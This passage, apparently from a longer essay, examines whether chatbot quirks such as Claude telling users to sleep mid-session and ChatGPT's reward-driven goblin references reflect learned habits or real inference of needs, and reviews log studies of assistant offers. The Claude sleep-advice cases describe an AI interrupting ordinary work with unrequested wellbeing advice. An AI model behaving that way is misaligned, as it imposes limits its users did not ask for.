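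Claude's users have complained that it interrupts conversations to recommend rest. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) reports that hundreds of them had described this behavior. Claude told one user, for the third time that night, to go to sleep. It gave another user the same advice at 8:30 in the morning and suggested continuing the next morning.

Sam McAllister of Anthropic responded on X on 11 May 2026, calling the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" that he hoped to fix in future models. According to IBM (2026), he also said that Claude sometimes told him to sleep during the day. He found the advice very useful when it was right but "too 'coddling' at times".

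A user needs advice to sleep only if they are tired or it is late. Moving the conversation from midnight to breakfast removes the need, as changing "bathroom" to "bedroom" does in the paint example. If the model still gives the advice, something other than the need is producing it, most likely a learned association. People who have worked for hours are often told to rest, and a long coding session resembles that situation at any time of day.

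Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, gave an explanation of this kind. Exame quotes him from *Fortune* as saying that the model was reflecting the many books in its training data about people's need for sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs Mind Simulation Lab, suggested that the model might produce closing phrases such as "good night" when its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is nearly full. IBM mentions two further theories. One is that the advice follows from Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave, which tells Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing and not to foster excessive engagement. The other is that the advice saves computing power by ending long sessions. Exame doubts this second theory because Anthropic had just arranged to get much more capacity.

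These are all guesses, but OpenAI traced a similar habit in ChatGPT to its training. Early in 2026, the model began to mention goblins and trolls in answers that had nothing to do with them. One product manager counted more than 20 references in one conversation. According to Exame, OpenAI said the habit came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward signal favoured metaphors about fantastic creatures 76.2% of the time. The habit then spread to users who had never chosen that personality. Training Claude to care about wellbeing could have had a similar effect, spreading advice to rest from conversations where it was good advice to others where it wasn't.

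Claude's mistimed morning advice is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude may not have known the time. A chat model depends on the app or the user for that. A model could infer from five hours of debugging that the user must be tired and wrongly assume that it is night, which would be a bad inference rather than a habit that ignores the user. When Claude counted how many times it had repeated its advice, it was also using the conversation, so the advice wasn't simply a fixed phrase.

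A researcher could separate these explanations by starting a long session with "It's half past eight in the morning and I've just got up." A model that infers whether the user needs sleep should stop recommending it, whereas one that associates long sessions with rest would continue. Developers could run the same test on a larger scale by giving a model better information about the time. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better sense of the user's local time. A similar change to Claude should reduce mistaken suggestions to sleep that result from not knowing the time, but not those that result from habit.

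Complaints are also weak evidence of how often the advice was appropriate. Suppose Claude recommended sleep in 9% of long conversations at night and 1% of those in the morning. It would be quite sensitive to the time, yet thousands of people could still receive the advice in the morning and post about it. Their posts would look the same if the rate were 5% at every hour.

Even if the sleep advice is only habit, Claude may infer what a user needs in other cases. It seemed to do so in Anthropic's experiment when a user mentioned a dangerous dose of Tylenol.

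### Counting offers in conversation logs

Records of ordinary conversations avoid the bias in complaints. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) uses WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers drew a random sample and kept English conversations with at least three user messages, which left 1,796 conversations containing 9,410 assistant turns that a user had replied to.

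They looked for *proposals*, defined as choices the assistant makes on its own initiative about how it will proceed. "I'll work out the paint next" would count, but "open the window" would not, because the user has to do it. They found 395 verified proposals, about 4 for every 100 assistant turns. This figure can't be compared directly with Barlow's "almost every response", because many closing offers would fall outside the definition.

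The researchers sorted users' responses into explicit acceptance, partial acceptance, implicit acceptance (the user carries on with the proposed activity without saying yes), revision, rejection, and no uptake. They conclude that conversations often continue without explicit agreement, so a study that searched only for "yes, please" would miss much of the uptake.

The sample may make offers look more welcome than they are, because it excludes short conversations and turns without a reply. Suppose 100 users receive an offer, 60 leave, 30 change the subject and 10 accept. The acceptance rate is 10% among all users but 25% among those who replied. The users who left might have had all they needed or found the offer tiresome.

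*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) reports that in 49 of 67 episodes of shopping advice (73.1%), the user sent no further message about the same purchase. In five of those 49, the user continued the conversation on an unrelated task, so counting every later message as a response would have raised the number of follow-ups from 18 to 23. The logs don't record whether the users who didn't follow up bought anything.

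People don't always accept help, even from an agent designed to be proactive. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied PITCH, an agent that checks in with users every morning and evening to help them plan and reflect. The researchers coded 1,423 user turns from 336 sessions over 14 days. In an average session, users ignored the agent in 24.0% of their turns and complied with it in 8.6%. They described plans in 21.5% and reported progress in 18.4%, so ignoring a prompt didn't mean abandoning the conversation. But people expect a planning agent to start conversations, and they may react differently when a chat assistant adds an offer to an answer.

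None of these counts measures how often users have to ask for something the assistant could have covered. To measure this, a researcher could take each user's second message and have judges decide whether the first answer could reasonably have addressed it, given only what the user had said by then. For example, after the answer "About four hours", a question about the shower would count, but one about a leaking roof would not.

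In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message and lets the user accept the prediction by pressing Tab. This is user-turn generation judged by real users. The share of predictions they accept would be a more direct measure of how well the system anticipates them, though it would not show whether the system uses those predictions in its own answers. OpenAI notes that users can also edit a prediction before sending it.

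### What a change between versions can show

ChatGPT's responses began to end differently in March 2026, although what people write about heart surgery had hardly changed. The rate of offers must therefore depend heavily on later training or on instructions, and outsiders often can't tell which. In January, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every chat, and didn't mention retraining.

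*Quality Over Clicks* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose prompt requires exactly three follow-up options, written from the user's perspective. The options should narrow a broad request and broaden a specific one. Because the prompt sets the number of suggestions, that number isn't evidence for or against foresight, but choosing three good ones could still require the model to predict what the shopper will want to know.

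The same applies to a change between versions. Suppose an old version ends 20 of every 100 answers with an offer and its replacement ends 80 that way. The extra 60 offers could come from training that strengthened a habit, or from training that made the model more likely to work out the user's next question before it finishes the answer. The March update may have removed the words "If you want" without affecting whatever process chose the topics.

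To learn more, a researcher would have to give both versions the same conversations, varying who is asking about the heart valve and why. Time for this is limited because OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant three months after replacing it. If the newer version made more offers but those offers were no better suited to the patient, the student or the quiz writer, a stronger habit of making offers would be the simpler explanation. If the offers suited each person better, the model would probably have become better at inferring needs, though it might still not plan its offers.
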